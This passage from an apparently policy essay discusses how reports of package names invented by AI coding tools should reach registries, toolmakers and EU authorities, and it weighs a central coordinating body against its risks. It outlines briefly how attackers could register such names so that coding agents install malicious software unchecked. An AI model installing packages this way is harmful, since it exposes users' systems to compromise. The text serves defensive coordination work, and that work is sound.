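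The clearest duty to report falls on the company that followed the bad advice, but its programmer may never learn that the package name came from a model. The authorities would then record an ordinary malicious package. The European Commission could improve this with little effort by stating in its guidance that a coding agent has a vulnerability if it installs software without checking the source. Regulators can fine manufacturers that fail to report, so an agent's maker would have a reason to add the check before the first attack.

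The rest of the Act applies from December 2027. It will require manufacturers to have a policy for handling reports from outsiders, and it will let anyone notify a national team or ENISA about threats to a product. A researcher could then tell a European authority about a package name that an attacker could register, though the authority would still need PyPI to block the name.

### What one central body would gain

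If five groups independently find the same shared names and each reports them to the same eleven recipients, they send $5 \times 11 = 55$ reports. With a central body, the five groups each send it one report and it sends one to each recipient, for a total of $5 + 11 = 16$.

A central body would also see all the replies together. If GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor each said the others should fix the problem, as in the earlier example of a cloned repository, a coordinator could ask all three together which of them would add a check. They could all still refuse, but none could do so assuming that someone else was handling it.

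### The risk of one central list

The obvious danger is a break-in. Moussouris asks why attackers would hack more than a thousand projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Luta Security gives the same warning about Gold Eagle in its advice.

Stealing a central list of invented package names would help an attacker less than it might seem, because the attacker could run another sweep to find such names. A sweep wouldn't show how often real users receive each name, which developers know, or how often people try to install it, which registries know. A central body that combined the two would have a ranking of the best targets, which it doesn't need. Developers and registries could instead each apply their own threshold and submit only the names above it, in alphabetical order and without counts.

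The body could also delete each package name from its working list as soon as the registries confirmed that they had blocked it. A thief would then get only the few names still waiting to be blocked. The body shouldn't store domains or repository addresses that nobody can block, and could pass them straight to the brand or company concerned.

### Delay and who gets left out

A slow central body might be worse than none. People registered roughly one of Churilov's names a week. If an analyst took two months to get to a report, people would register about eight more of those names, though probably none of the 104 shared ones. Those are average rates from a period when few people were looking for such names.

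More people will probably look for these errors as the tools improve. An engineer at the software company Red Hat wrote in April that several independent groups using AI were reporting the same software flaws while the first report was still confidential (Lang, 2026). Anyone who finds invented names should likewise assume that somebody else will have the same list within weeks.

Researchers can avoid most of the delay by writing to the registry and the central body on the same day. PyPI answered Churilov's email without any intermediary. The central body is more useful for the slower work of persuading developers and toolmakers to change their products, where a delay of a few weeks matters less.

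The remaining problem is that the people who could block an invented name may not be members of a sharing centre. These centres usually serve companies that pay dues, and the AI-ISAC plan concerns critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. The people able to block the name may be a few volunteers who run the registry for a small programming language and have nobody to attend meetings or sign a confidentiality agreement. If the members learned of a name and the registry didn't, the members could protect their own customers, but everyone else would remain exposed.

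A central body should therefore send reports to every affected registry, whether or not it has joined, and require only that the registry keep the names private until it has blocked them. Somebody also has to pay for the registry's time. Luta Security says that finding flaws was never the bottleneck, and recommends that governments fund the open-source maintainers who fix them. For a registry run by volunteers, a few paid hours a month would probably help more than a seat on a committee.
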